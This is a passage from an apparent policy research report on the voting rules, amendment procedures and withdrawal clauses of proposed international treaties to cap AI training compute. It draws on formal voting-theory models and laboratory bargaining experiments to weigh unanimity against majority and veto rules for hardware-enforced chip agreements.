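The Council has to send every party the text of a proposed amendment, with its reasons and expected effects, but Article XIV gives the recipients no way to delay the amendment or stay under the old terms. All parties can attend a review conference every three years, but the conference has no power to change anything. Each party also has a representative in the division that sets the boundaries of restricted research, but either Council member can veto the division's decisions. The ordinary parties cannot vote themselves onto the Council, because that would require an amendment,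 which only the Council can adopt. Under the text, major revisions require the support of only two parties, although Scher and colleagues say in their notes that such revisions "require substantial support from the parties".

C might accept these terms. It has little influence over American or Chinese AI development today, and membership would bring access to chips that the draft denies to outsiders. Rivalry between the two Council members would also give C some protection, since a rule aimed at C would need both to agree. But both might find Article VI useful for holding back a third power. It lets the Council cap the world's annual production of AI chips and requires the Council's consensus for any transfer of chip-making equipment.

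### Pressure to relax the limits

Scher and colleagues describe their agreement as "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds" because relaxing them takes consensus. This is right when only one Council member is under pressure. If American companies persuaded their government to seek a higher limit, China could refuse. Consensus gives less protection when both members face the same pressure, such as a desire for economic growth or fear of a non-member that is catching up, because no third government could object.

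As in the invented agreement, a fixed limit also loosens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after three years what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The research ban should slow this progress, but some may continue, which is why the technical body is supposed to test new models. If it does, the threshold would have to fall to keep the risk constant, and either Council member could block the reduction.

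The emergency power only postpones this problem. If researchers published a training method that needed a tenth of the computation, the Director-General could lower the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. But if the United States approved the change and China did not, the old limit would return after thirty days. At the chip speeds the draft assumes, a thousand H100s could then complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

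That run would still need the consent of an American inspector, so the United States could block it and every other run above 10²² FLOP, one at a time. For large training runs, the inspectors' veto makes up for much of the weakness of the emergency clause.

It does not help with the other emergency measures. For example, Scher and colleagues think the limit on unmonitored clusters may have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. An emergency order lowering it would lapse after thirty days, but the draft initially allows states 120 days to find and consolidate the larger clusters, so many owners could wait for the order to expire.

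The lapse does protect the parties against a Director-General who panics or abuses the power. If an emergency limit instead continued until both Council members agreed to end it, a Director-General allied with one government could bind the other indefinitely, and it seems unlikely that either government would accept that.

### An earlier version with fifteen votes

An earlier version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a different emergency clause. Its Council had 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had guaranteed seats but no vetoes, and the other ten seats were elected. If the Council could not agree on an emergency change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting could keep it in force. With the minimum ten members present, six votes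 would be enough, even if the United States and China both voted against.

Routine changes to the thresholds also took a Council majority. Under the same website's *Article XIV*, however, a third of all parties had to support considering an amendment to the main text, and a single negative vote could defeat it. If the Council recommended an amendment, it passed unless a party rejected it within 90 days.

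C would have been much better off under these rules, because it could have won a lower limit without A's consent and nobody could have rewritten the treaty over its objection. The November version removed both advantages and gave the two largest powers a veto over everything. Scher and colleagues explain that decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". Aarne and Petrie had similarly predicted that, for chips, major powers would not accept a rule under which others could outvote them.

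### Leaving the rule for later, or letting the limit expire

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10²⁴ limit two years earlier, drawing partly on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation blueprint. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the limit, which Miotti expected to need lowering as algorithms improved. A future agency would adjust the limit, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. The treaty has no article on amendments and no voting rule for the agency or the parties' meetings. Until those negotiations succeeded, a state could presumably reject a new limit and keep the old one. The parties would also choose a decision rule after learning who stood to gain from it.

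In these drafts, the limit continues if the parties cannot agree to change it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

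A state that wanted to resume the race could then reject both the conditions and the extension. A refusal can thus remove the limit, whereas under Scher and colleagues' draft, one Council member's refusal keeps it in place. This also gives leverage to the opposite side from Aarne and Petrie's design, where the chips lock at expiry. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems unlikely, the parties could name a subset of signatories whose agreement would be enough to start the next phase.

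### Weighted votes

Weighted voting could give more votes to states with more at stake without giving each of them a veto. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes its model from the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. According to the paper, Intelsat allocated votes by expected use of the system. The United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it.

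Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States had to win some European support. On some matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it forever. Under Scher and colleagues' deadline, by contrast, an emergency change lapses if the Council stays deadlocked. Intelsat's experience is weak evidence of how well its formula would handle a serious conflict, because the members made most decisions unanimously. In 1973 a new agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent.

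Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, eight other founding members would share 15 per cent, and countries that respected the rules would share 10 per cent. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The note says that it is work in progress and that many of its specifics are probably wrong.

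Voting power depends on equity. Most decisions require a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, including treaty amendments, require two-thirds of the vote. Changing the 10²⁷ threshold is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently raise or lower it alone.

The United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. Companies can buy equity, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. Under the note's summary, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty text in the appendix omits this condition.

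| Draft | Who can change the compute limit | Who can amend the text | If they cannot agree | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | A future agency, with no voting rule | No rule given | Old limit continues | 6 months |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, September 2025 | A majority of a 15-member Council | All parties, with no objections | Old limit continues; emergency changes lapse after 30 days | 12 months |
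| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes | The US and China together | Old limit continues; emergency changes lapse after 30 days | 12 months, with surrender of chips |
| Forethought, January 2026 | Apparently the US alone | Two-thirds of votes | Old limit continues | No rule given |
| Finke, July 2026 | All parties, or a named subset | No rule given | Agreement ends after five years | 4 months |

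### Leaving a hardware-enforced agreement

A party outside Scher and colleagues' Council can escape an amendment it dislikes only by withdrawing. Article XV allows a state to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a common formula in arms control. The state must give twelve months' notice and spend that time helping inspectors to certify that it will be unable to train dangerous AI. Article XV of the September version already contained both duties. The November text specifies that the state must either place its chip-making equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip threshold in custody approved by the Council or make them permanently inoperable. After it withdraws, other states may still sabotage or attack its facilities if they find credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

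An amendment can take effect as soon as the Council agrees, so C would have to comply with it for up to a year and then lose its AI hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. They want high barriers to withdrawal because one state's departure to build superintelligence could prompt others to follow.

A Council member faces lower barriers. It can block any amendment that might make it want to leave. If it gives notice for another reason, the draft does not suspend its vote during the notice year, so it could still veto new limits and help decide who takes custody of its chips.

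A departing state could also break its promise to surrender them. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make this harder, but don't include them in the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, chips could require licences that several parties had to renew, or important data centres could be put in third countries, which could seize them. With licences, the notice period would give a departing state little protection, because the other parties could stop renewing on the day it announced its departure. Aarne and Petrie's hostage problem would also return.

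Finke assumes that no state can switch off another's chips, and proposes that a state leaving the agreement give only four months' notice, with no surrender. A state would leave mainly because an outside state had started to catch up, and four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke also argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. If that is right, the surrender clause might lead a dissatisfied government to stay in the agreement and cheat.

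Forethought's project would also have kill switches, in case the United States seizes the data centres after they produce AGI. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to the switches, but the note does not specify how many would have to act together. If one leader were enough, New Zealand could halt a project in which it might hold about 2 per cent of the votes.

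## Formal models of voting thresholds and commitment

Economists and political scientists have modelled voting thresholds for decades, mostly for legislatures, committees and international organisations. Several of their results depend on whether a government can ignore a vote it loses, and hardware enforcement would make that harder.

### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic trade-off in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Raising the threshold gives each member more protection from decisions that others take against its interests, but members then spend longer reaching agreement and lose the benefit of changes that fail to pass. The best threshold minimizes the sum of these losses.

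In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) summarise Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity. A simple majority may adopt a harmful project because the losing minority bears part of the cost, whereas unanimity allows only projects that leave nobody worse off. They also cite Guttman's 1998 reply that unanimity blocks many projects whose gains far exceed their losses. Guttman showed that when winners and losers have similar stakes, a simple majority minimises the combined loss from adopting harmful projects and blocking beneficial ones.

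An example shows how fast the two costs change. Suppose each approver accepts a proposed update with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all five accept it is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A 4-of-5 rule also passes the update when exactly one approver refuses, which adds 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the chance that one approver, B, opposes an update but is bound by it anyway.

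| Rule | Update passes | B opposes it and it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 94% | 16% |
| 4-of-5 | 74% | 8% |
| 5-of-5 | 33% | 0% |
| 10-of-15 | 94% | 17% |
| 12-of-15 | 65% | 9% |
| 15-of-15 | 3.5% | 0% |

Increasing the number of approvers from five to fifteen makes unanimous approval very unlikely, but under a four-fifths rule it lowers the chance of passage only from 74 to 65 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, updates are more likely to pass with fifteen approvers than with five, because two-thirds of five rounds up to four, or 80 per cent.

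The best five-member rule for B depends on how much an unwelcome update would harm it compared with how much a welcome one would benefit it. Raising the threshold from four to five matters only when exactly four members approve. B is then four times as likely to be an approver as to be the one who refuses, so it should insist on unanimity only if the harm is more than four times the benefit. By the same reasoning, B should prefer 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 if the harm is less than one and a half times the benefit.

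Real approvers would not decide independently, because governments read the same evidence about AI and allies tend to vote together. Even if each approver still accepts 80 per cent of proposals, the pass rate depends on how their objections overlap. If all five always reached the same decision, every rule in the top half of the table would pass 80 per cent of proposals. If each objected to a different fifth of the proposals, unanimity would pass none and 4-of-5 would pass all of them. Negotiators also rewrite a proposal until enough governments will sign it, so these percentages are not forecasts of how often an agreement would change.

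### Veto players and the fallback

Predicting which changes will pass requires knowing what each party wants and what happens if they fail to agree. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose consent a change requires. In his theory, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart, but adding one whose preferences lie between those of the others has no effect.

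In a simple example, three states share a compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. A cautious state would prefer 10²⁴, a moderate one 10²⁵ and a permissive one 10²⁶. Each state judges a limit by how many factors of ten separate it from the one it prefers. Under unanimity the limit stays where it is, because the cautious state would block any increase and the permissive one any decrease, whether or not the moderate state also has a veto. Under a two-of-three rule the limit also stays, since no two states would both gain from the same change.

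Algorithms then improve, and each state's preferred limit falls tenfold, to 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The permissive state now prefers the existing limit of 10²⁵, so it would block any change under unanimity. Under two-of-three, the cautious and moderate states can lower the limit to 10²⁴, and no other limit would then win two votes against it.

Unanimity only delays revision here. After another tenfold improvement, the three states would prefer limits of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴, so all of them would want a limit below the old one of 10²⁵. The permissive state would then accept anything down to 10²³, because that is as far below its preferred limit as the old limit is above it.

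The outcome also depends on who may make proposals. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and a fixed fallback applies if the others reject it. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the proposer can demand. Suppose that after the first improvement only the cautious state may propose a limit, under the two-of-three rule. It can offer slightly more than 10²³, and the moderate state will accept because that limit is slightly closer to its preferred 10²⁴ than the old one is.

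Now suppose the rules expire and the chips lock unless the states agree on a new limit. The cautious state dislikes this outcome about as much as a limit ten times too high. The other two have more to lose, and dislike it as much as a limit ten thousand times too high or too low. Under unanimity, the permissive state can no longer keep the limit at 10²⁵ by refusing to sign. The cautious state would rather let the chips lock than accept a limit above 10²⁴, and the permissive state would accept almost any limit to keep them running.

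The outcome changes again if the limit ends when talks fail, as it would under Finke's five-year agreement. Suppose the permissive state dislikes having no limit as much as having one ten times too high, while the other two states regard having no limit as a disaster. The table shows the result of unanimous bargaining under each fallback, assuming one state makes a final offer and a state signs when it is indifferent.

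| If the states do not agree | Cautious state makes the final offer | Permissive state makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|
| Old limit of 10²⁵ continues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Chips lock | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Limit ends | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |

All three states have a veto in every row, but the limit varies by a factor of 100. When the fallback is a lockdown, the state that fears it least gains bargaining power. Under two-of-three voting with open proposals, the limit would settle at 10²⁴ whatever the fallback. But if one state could make a final offer, with a lockdown as the alternative, the moderate state would accept 10²³ if the cautious state made the offer, or 10²⁵ if the permissive state did.

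In *Conclave*, Kwiek finds a similar shift in a committee that votes repeatedly between two options until one wins the required majority, with each delay leaving members worse off. The median voter decides the outcome under simple majority, but a supermajority rule moves power to voters with more extreme preferences. A lockdown that continues until enough approvers sign would impose this kind of delay. The majority extension that Aarne and Petrie propose would prevent the lockdown in the three-state example, because the moderate and permissive states would both rather extend the old limit than let the chips lock.

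Governments can also commit themselves before the talks begin. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models bargaining in which each player may declare that it will reject any offer below some level, and the declaration binds with a given probability. Under unanimity, inefficient outcomes are always possible, and efficient ones are possible only if the group is small enough and the declarations are likely enough to bind. A legislature could make such a declaration by forbidding its officials to sign any limit below 10²⁵.

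With chip enforcement, the firmware determines the fallback, which is what the chips will do if a ruleset lapses. The parties choose that firmware before they know who will benefit. Under an ordinary treaty, each government decides what to do after the lapse, and some may keep observing the old limit.

### When the losers can ignore the vote

Most voting models assume that everybody obeys the result. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, drop this assumption because nobody can force a sovereign state to comply. They wanted to explain why so many international organisations use unanimity, even though some kind of majority rule is nearly always optimal in models with perfect enforcement.

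In one model, a group of states repeatedly votes on joint actions. An action benefits the members only if all of them take part. Taking part costs some members less than the benefit and others more, and each member knows only its own cost. The members choose the voting rule before they know which side of future issues they will be on, so they all want the rule with the highest average payoff.

Suppose there are five members and a successful action brings each of them a benefit of 1. Taking part costs a supporter 0.5 and an opponent 1.6, so a supporter gains 0.5 and an opponent loses 0.6. With three supporters the group gains 0.3 in total, and with two it loses 0.8. If votes bind, 3-of-5 is therefore the best rule.

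If votes don't bind, an opponent can save 0.6 by ignoring a lost vote. The others respond by ending cooperation for good. Let U be the average value of each future decision to a member. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a government gives to the next decision compared with the present one. The outvoted state complies only if

0.6 ≤ U × δ / (1 − δ).

If each member supports an action with probability 0.8, as before, U is 0.29 under 3-of-5, and compliance requires a δ of at least 0.67. Raising the threshold to 4-of-5 increases the required δ to 0.68, because an outvoted state gains just as much by cheating while U falls slightly, to 0.28. Unanimity works at any δ because no state has to act against its interests, but it reduces U to 0.16. Maggi and Morelli prove more generally that patient governments should use the majority rule that would be best under full enforcement, while impatient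 ones should use unanimity.

Patience here depends on a government's circumstances as well as its character. A government gives less weight to the future if it may soon lose office or if the organisation it belongs to rarely takes decisions. Majority voting would therefore be easier to sustain in an AI agreement whose members met to revise its rules every three months than in one whose members met every five years.

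Maggi and Morelli draw several other conclusions:

- Majority voting is easier to sustain when members' interests are more alike. One might expect similar members to favour unanimity, but similarity makes the organisation more valuable to each of them and so raises the cost of wrecking it.
- For intermediate values of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes issues and a majority on technical ones.
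- Payments to the losers make majority voting possible at somewhat lower values of δ. They can't solve the problem for very impatient governments, because the winners would refuse to pay.
- As an organisation gains members, it may move from unanimity to majority voting but never back. The European Union and the International Standards Organization both moved in this direction.

If chips enforced every decision, an outvoted state could not save the 0.6. Majority voting would then be best however impatient the governments were, and the value of each decision in the example would rise from 0.16 to 0.29. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a lower threshold for signed updates than for ordinary treaty amendments.

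The argument relies on chips making it impossible to ignore a vote, but an outvoted state might still delay an update, tamper with its hardware or build chips without the ruleset. It might also gain far more by doing so than in Maggi and Morelli's model, where one state's refusal destroys the benefit for everyone, including itself. Maggi and Morelli deliberately exclude benefits that a defector could share, because these would create a separate temptation to free-ride. In Aarne and Petrie's race game, by contrast, a cheater can profit from its rivals' restraint.

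Enforcement also does nothing to make states join. The members in the model choose a rule before they know their interests, but the leading AI powers already have a fair idea of theirs. Suppose one of the five states expects to support only 30 per cent of decisions, while the others still support 80 per cent. On average, it would lose about 0.2 per decision under an enforced 3-of-5 rule and about 0.05 under 4-of-5. It would gain only under unanimity, by about 0.06. Such a state might have joined an ordinary organisation with majority voting, expecting to ignore the decisions that hurt it most, but it would have good reason to stay out if its own chips enforced those decisions.

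A right to leave can make up for the lack of a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among international organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common in those with weighted or majority voting than in those that decide unanimously. They argue that weaker states join when a free right to exit insures them against later policy changes. The correlation supports this explanation but does not prove it. If it is right, weaker states would be less willing to join a chip agreement that combined majority voting with costly withdrawal, for example because a departing state would have to replace every restricted chip.

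### Waiting for better evidence

Approvers who refuse an update can usually consider it again later, when they know more. The option to reconsider can only help a single decision-maker, but Messner and Polborn show that it can harm a group and that it raises the best voting threshold.

In their model, a group votes on a project that it cannot reverse. If the members reject it, they vote again in a second period. In each period, the project brings each member either 1 or nothing, with equal probability, and costs every member the same amount, c, between 0 and 1. At the first vote, members know only whether they would benefit in the first period. They learn whether they would benefit in the second period before voting again.

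If the group could vote only once, a simple majority would be best on average. A second vote changes how members behave in the first one. A member who would lose from a good project today rejects it, hoping it will pass later, when they may be among the winners. A member who would gain from a bad project today may vote for it because it will probably pass next time anyway. A higher threshold weakens both motives by making later adoption less likely.

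When all values of c are equally likely, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (64 per cent) and two-thirds of the members, apart from rounding to whole votes. This is 4-of-5 for five approvers and 10-of-15 for fifteen. In a small group, the choice of threshold makes only a modest difference. For five members, Messner and Polborn's formula gives an average payoff of 0.216 under 3-of-5, 0.224 under 4-of-5 and 0.198 under unanimity. These rules all let the group wait. If it had to decide once and for all by simple majority, it would get more, 0.234.

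Messner and Polborn state that simple majority is the worst rule when waiting is possible, worse even than unanimity. Their formula supports this for groups of nine or more, but unanimity does worse than simple majority in groups of five or seven. The exception matters for chip agreements because most proposals would have only a few approvers.

Approvers can undo a bad ruleset by signing another update, which might make it easier to reverse than a bad building project. Messner and Polborn cover this possibility by also considering projects that the group can cancel in the second period, using the same threshold. They find that the best threshold is no lower for these projects and remains between 7/11 and three-quarters. Under simple majority, a project in a large group starts or stops whenever a few members change sides, even if it does much more good than harm. A supermajority rule usually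 leaves in place whatever the group adopted first, which leads members to judge a project by its long-run value.

A compute limit differs from both versions of the model in one respect. The parties can reverse a reduction in the limit with another update, but they can't easily undo an increase, because models trained in the meantime will still exist. In this model, irreversibility alone does not justify requiring more signatures to loosen the limit than to tighten it. The best threshold rises when the losers' loss is large compared with the winners' gains. In the version with a single vote, the best rule for five members rises from 3-of-5 when c is 0.5 to unanimity when c is 0.75. The case for a higher threshold on loosening would therefore have to depend on how much damage a mistaken increase could do.

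The model assumes that those who lose a vote obey the result, so enforcement by chips brings an international agreement closer to the model. The assumption about changing interests is harder to satisfy. If today's winners will probably also win tomorrow, waiting reveals less, and the best threshold moves back towards simple majority. A government whose companies lead in AI can be fairly sure that a lower limit will hurt those companies next year too, but it may know much less about how dangerous the next generation of models will be.

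Messner and Polborn also find that the option to wait would no longer do harm if the group could use a low threshold for the first vote and a higher one for the second. They doubt that this would usually work in practice, since nobody could objectively distinguish a new proposal from a reworded old one. A chip could not make this distinction either, because it has no reliable record of proposals that failed to gather enough signatures.

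### Rules for changing the rule

Buchanan and Tullock recognised that a group choosing a voting rule must already have some way of deciding, and asked, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, quote the question and argue that Buchanan and Tullock then avoided it. Barbera and Jackson instead ask which rules would survive a vote held under those same rules, and call such rules self-stable.

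California's rule for school bonds failed this test. Bonds needed the support of two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000 a proposition to reduce it to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote.

In Barbera and Jackson's model, each member knows how likely it is to support future changes but not which changes it will support. Members who expect to support change more often than the others prefer a lower threshold. This preference depends only on how members compare with each other, so five governments that each welcomed one proposal in a hundred would still all choose 3-of-5, because on the rare occasions when three of them wanted a change, each would be more likely to be one of those three than one of the two opposed.

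When members differ in how often they support change, there may be no stable rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five members support change half the time, a fourth does so three-eighths of the time and a fifth three-sixteenths. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the first four members vote to reduce the threshold to three. The first three then reduce it to two. The last two members then have enough votes to raise it back to three.

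The parties can escape this cycle by ruling out thresholds of half or less, and Barbera and Jackson prove that some stable rule then always exists. They can also use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. A simple majority for ordinary decisions, amendable only by unanimity, is stable for any group in the model, because at least one member won't want the threshold raised and at least one won't want it lowered.

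Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the voting rule does not always keep the rule in place. In another example, five of 16 members almost never support change and the other 11 almost always do. The 11 want a threshold below simple majority, and they can adopt one because they make up just over two-thirds of the group.

For signed updates, the closest equivalent would be to let three of five approvers change the compute limit but require all five to change the number of signatures required or the list of keys. Petrie and Aarne's basic program uses one threshold for everything, so it lacks this protection. Making the threshold easier to change than the limit would be worse. If changing the limit took four signatures but changing the threshold took only three, C, D and E could first reduce the requirement to three and then pass their limit.

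A chip would apply the higher threshold automatically, so a majority could not get around it by reinterpreting the text, as it might with a national constitution, which depends on courts and officials to apply its amendment clause. But if amendments required unanimity, the parties would be unable to make any if one of them lost its key. Barbera and Jackson's result assumes a fixed membership, equal votes and members who care as much about winning a change as about preventing one. A great power that could lose its lead in AI through one update would not fit the last assumption, and might refuse majority voting on the limit however well the chips protected the amendment rule.

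### A cap with freedom beneath it

Voting thresholds are one way to combine commitment with flexibility. Dal Bó's *Supermajority Voting Rules* models a government that wants the public to believe it will keep to its monetary policy, but also needs to respond to economic shocks that arrive after people have formed their expectations. In the model, a committee with a well-chosen supermajority rule can solve this problem as well as an ideally conservative central banker, because the rule favours the existing policy but allows change when enough members support it. If the members choose the rule by simple majority, they settle on the supermajority that the median member prefers. Dal Bó offers this as a reason why constitutional reform usually requires more than a simple majority.

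Another approach is to fix in advance which choices will be available and leave people free to choose among them. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but will also learn private information about how much spending is necessary. Leaving every choice open lets the person use this information but also overspend, and removing all choice prevents both. They prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Under a fairly mild condition, no other restriction is needed, and the person should be free to save any amount above the minimum.

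Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to governments that spend too much and to people who ignore the effects of their choices on others. The second case resembles an AI agreement because some of the benefit of one state's restraint goes to other states. The agreement would set a maximum amount of computation rather than a minimum level of savings.

Suppose a government's need for computation in a given year is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the average, and only that government knows the figure. Suppose also that the government gives the benefits of restraint 80 per cent of the weight that the parties as a group would give them. A government with a need of 1.0 will then use as much computation as the group would consider right for a need of 1.25. The best cap is that amount. It binds when the need is above 1.0, which is half the time, and it is right on average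 in those cases because their average need is 1.25. If the government gave the benefits of restraint 90 per cent of their full weight, the best cap would be looser and would bind only 27 per cent of the time.

In the 80 per cent case, a cap alone is enough if the probability density of need falls by no more than about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in need, over the range where the government is free to choose. If it falls faster, the parties can do better by also forbidding some intermediate amounts.

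Chips would provide the commitment that this model assumes, because they would block computation above a cap, whereas a government can break its own spending cap. Even with better monitoring, there would be reason to leave states some freedom, since a chip can measure how much computation a state uses but not how much it needs.

The model has no voting rule, and it assumes the parties know the range of possible needs when they set the cap. Petrie and Aarne's adjustable parameter, with its fixed range, requires similar foresight. A tenfold improvement in algorithms, like the one behind C's proposal, would make the original cap wrong for every level of need. The parties would still have to decide how many signatures are needed to change the cap.

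## Laboratory experiments on unanimity, majority and veto

Buchanan and Tullock's case against unanimity depends partly on the claim that people bargain harder when each of them can block a deal. Miller and Vanberg tested this claim in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* on 48 Oxford students, half of whom decided by majority and half by unanimity.

### Dividing £20

The students bargained in groups of three over how to divide £20. Each member proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and the computer picked one proposal at random. If that proposal had enough votes, the game ended. Otherwise the pot shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. Each student played 15 games, with the groups reshuffled each time, and received the winnings from one game.

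Groups passed 87 per cent of first-round proposals under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. If these rates had held in later rounds, delay would have cost the groups about 1.5 per cent of the money under majority rule and 4 per cent under unanimity.

Part of this gap arises because unanimity requires one more vote, but the students also became more demanding under it. In theory, a player who rejects an offer can expect about 30 per cent of the current pot from the next round. Students who were offered roughly that much refused 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent of the time under majority rule. The rule made no difference to how they voted on more generous offers.

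Miller and Vanberg think the students refused more often under unanimity because refusing was safer. Under majority rule, a student who rejects an offer may get nothing from the next deal, whereas under unanimity the next proposer still needs that student's vote. The 22 refusals they could follow into a second round support this. Those students had turned down offers averaging 28 per cent of the pot, and their next offers averaged 32 per cent. Since the pot had shrunk, they gained only about 16 pence each time, while the group lost £2.

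The rules also produced different divisions. Under unanimity, 99 per cent of proposers asked for between 31 and 40 per cent for themselves. Under majority rule, about half the proposals in the first game were equal splits, but the students soon learned to leave somebody out, and in the last ten games more than three-quarters of proposals gave one member nothing. Majority rule left slightly more money to share, but a student had at least a one-in-four chance of being offered none of it. That might be acceptable to someone who expects many similar votes, but a government facing one decision about its AI industry can't count on later votes to make up for a loss.

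The experiment also leaves out much of what a veto protects against, because no member could end up with less than zero. A majority could exclude a member from the gains but could not impose a loss on it. In the invented agreement, B's main worry is a ruleset that would leave it worse off than before.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment in which larger groups took longer to agree under both rules. Unanimity again caused more delay than majority rule, but the difference was no greater in the larger groups. If members accepted or refused independently, as in the earlier table of pass rates, adding members would hurt unanimity much more than majority rule. Bargainers can avoid some of that harm by changing what they propose.

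Unanimity can be more efficient than majority rule when the amount at stake is uncertain. Under majority rule, a member who fears exclusion from a later majority has a reason to settle now, even if waiting would probably bring a larger sum. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) reports laboratory support for the prediction that majority rule can waste money in such cases and unanimity does not. This matters for AI because governments will often have to decide whether to wait for better evidence.

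### One member with a veto

Unanimity gives everyone a veto, but an AI agreement might give A alone a veto. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) reports experiments on this arrangement in groups of three that decided by majority, except that one member could block any proposal. According to *Dissertation abstract* (Sung, 2007), the money available shrank after each failure to agree, by 5 per cent in some committees and 50 per cent in others.

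Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one. Veto players were much less willing to compromise than the other members. Miller and Vanberg, summarizing the experiment, note that veto players also received larger shares, whether or not they had made the proposal. A veto would therefore protect A from harmful changes, but it would also let A demand concessions from the others in return for signing changes that benefit everyone.

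The fallback affected bargaining power in the laboratory too. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) gave some players a better fallback than others, and each rejected proposal risked ending the negotiations. Under unanimity, players with a better fallback demanded more and received better offers. Under majority rule, the other players often left them out because winning their votes required larger offers, and they could earn less than players with a worse fallback.

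The result under unanimity matches the earlier example in which the state that least feared a chip lockdown could extract the most. The result under majority rule may not apply to the leading AI powers, because three students can divide money without a fourth, while C, D and E gain little from a compute limit that A has refused to join.

### Voting on whether a change is good

The players in these bargaining games knew what they wanted. Those who vote on a chip update may instead share a goal but disagree about the facts, such as whether a new training method has made the old compute limit dangerous. A good voting rule would then combine what each of them knows.

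Unanimity can be a poor way to combine states' private evidence. Suppose three states must decide on an update that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has its own confidential evidence, which is right two-thirds of the time. If they adopted the update whenever at least two had favourable evidence, they would choose correctly 74 per cent of the time. Under unanimity, a state's refusal matters only if the other two have signed. If they have, they probably saw favourable evidence, so a state with unfavourable evidence may sign too. But if it always signed, the others could learn nothing from its signature. In equilibrium, a state with unfavourable evidence signs about a third of the time, and the group chooses correctly only 65 per cent of the time.

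In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer used this reasoning to argue that unanimous juries may convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this prediction. Subjects did sometimes vote against their own evidence, but the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

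In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) compared unanimity with majority rule with a veto, under which each member can vote for a change, vote against it or veto it. The change passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. They ran 48 sessions at the University of Bonn with 18 students in each.

The students played 50 rounds in groups of nine. In each round, the computer secretly chose a blue jar or a red jar, and each student saw one ball drawn from it. The group then voted, without discussion, on which jar it was. Everyone earned 100 points for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one. Red was the default, like an existing ruleset, and blue needed the group's approval, like an update.

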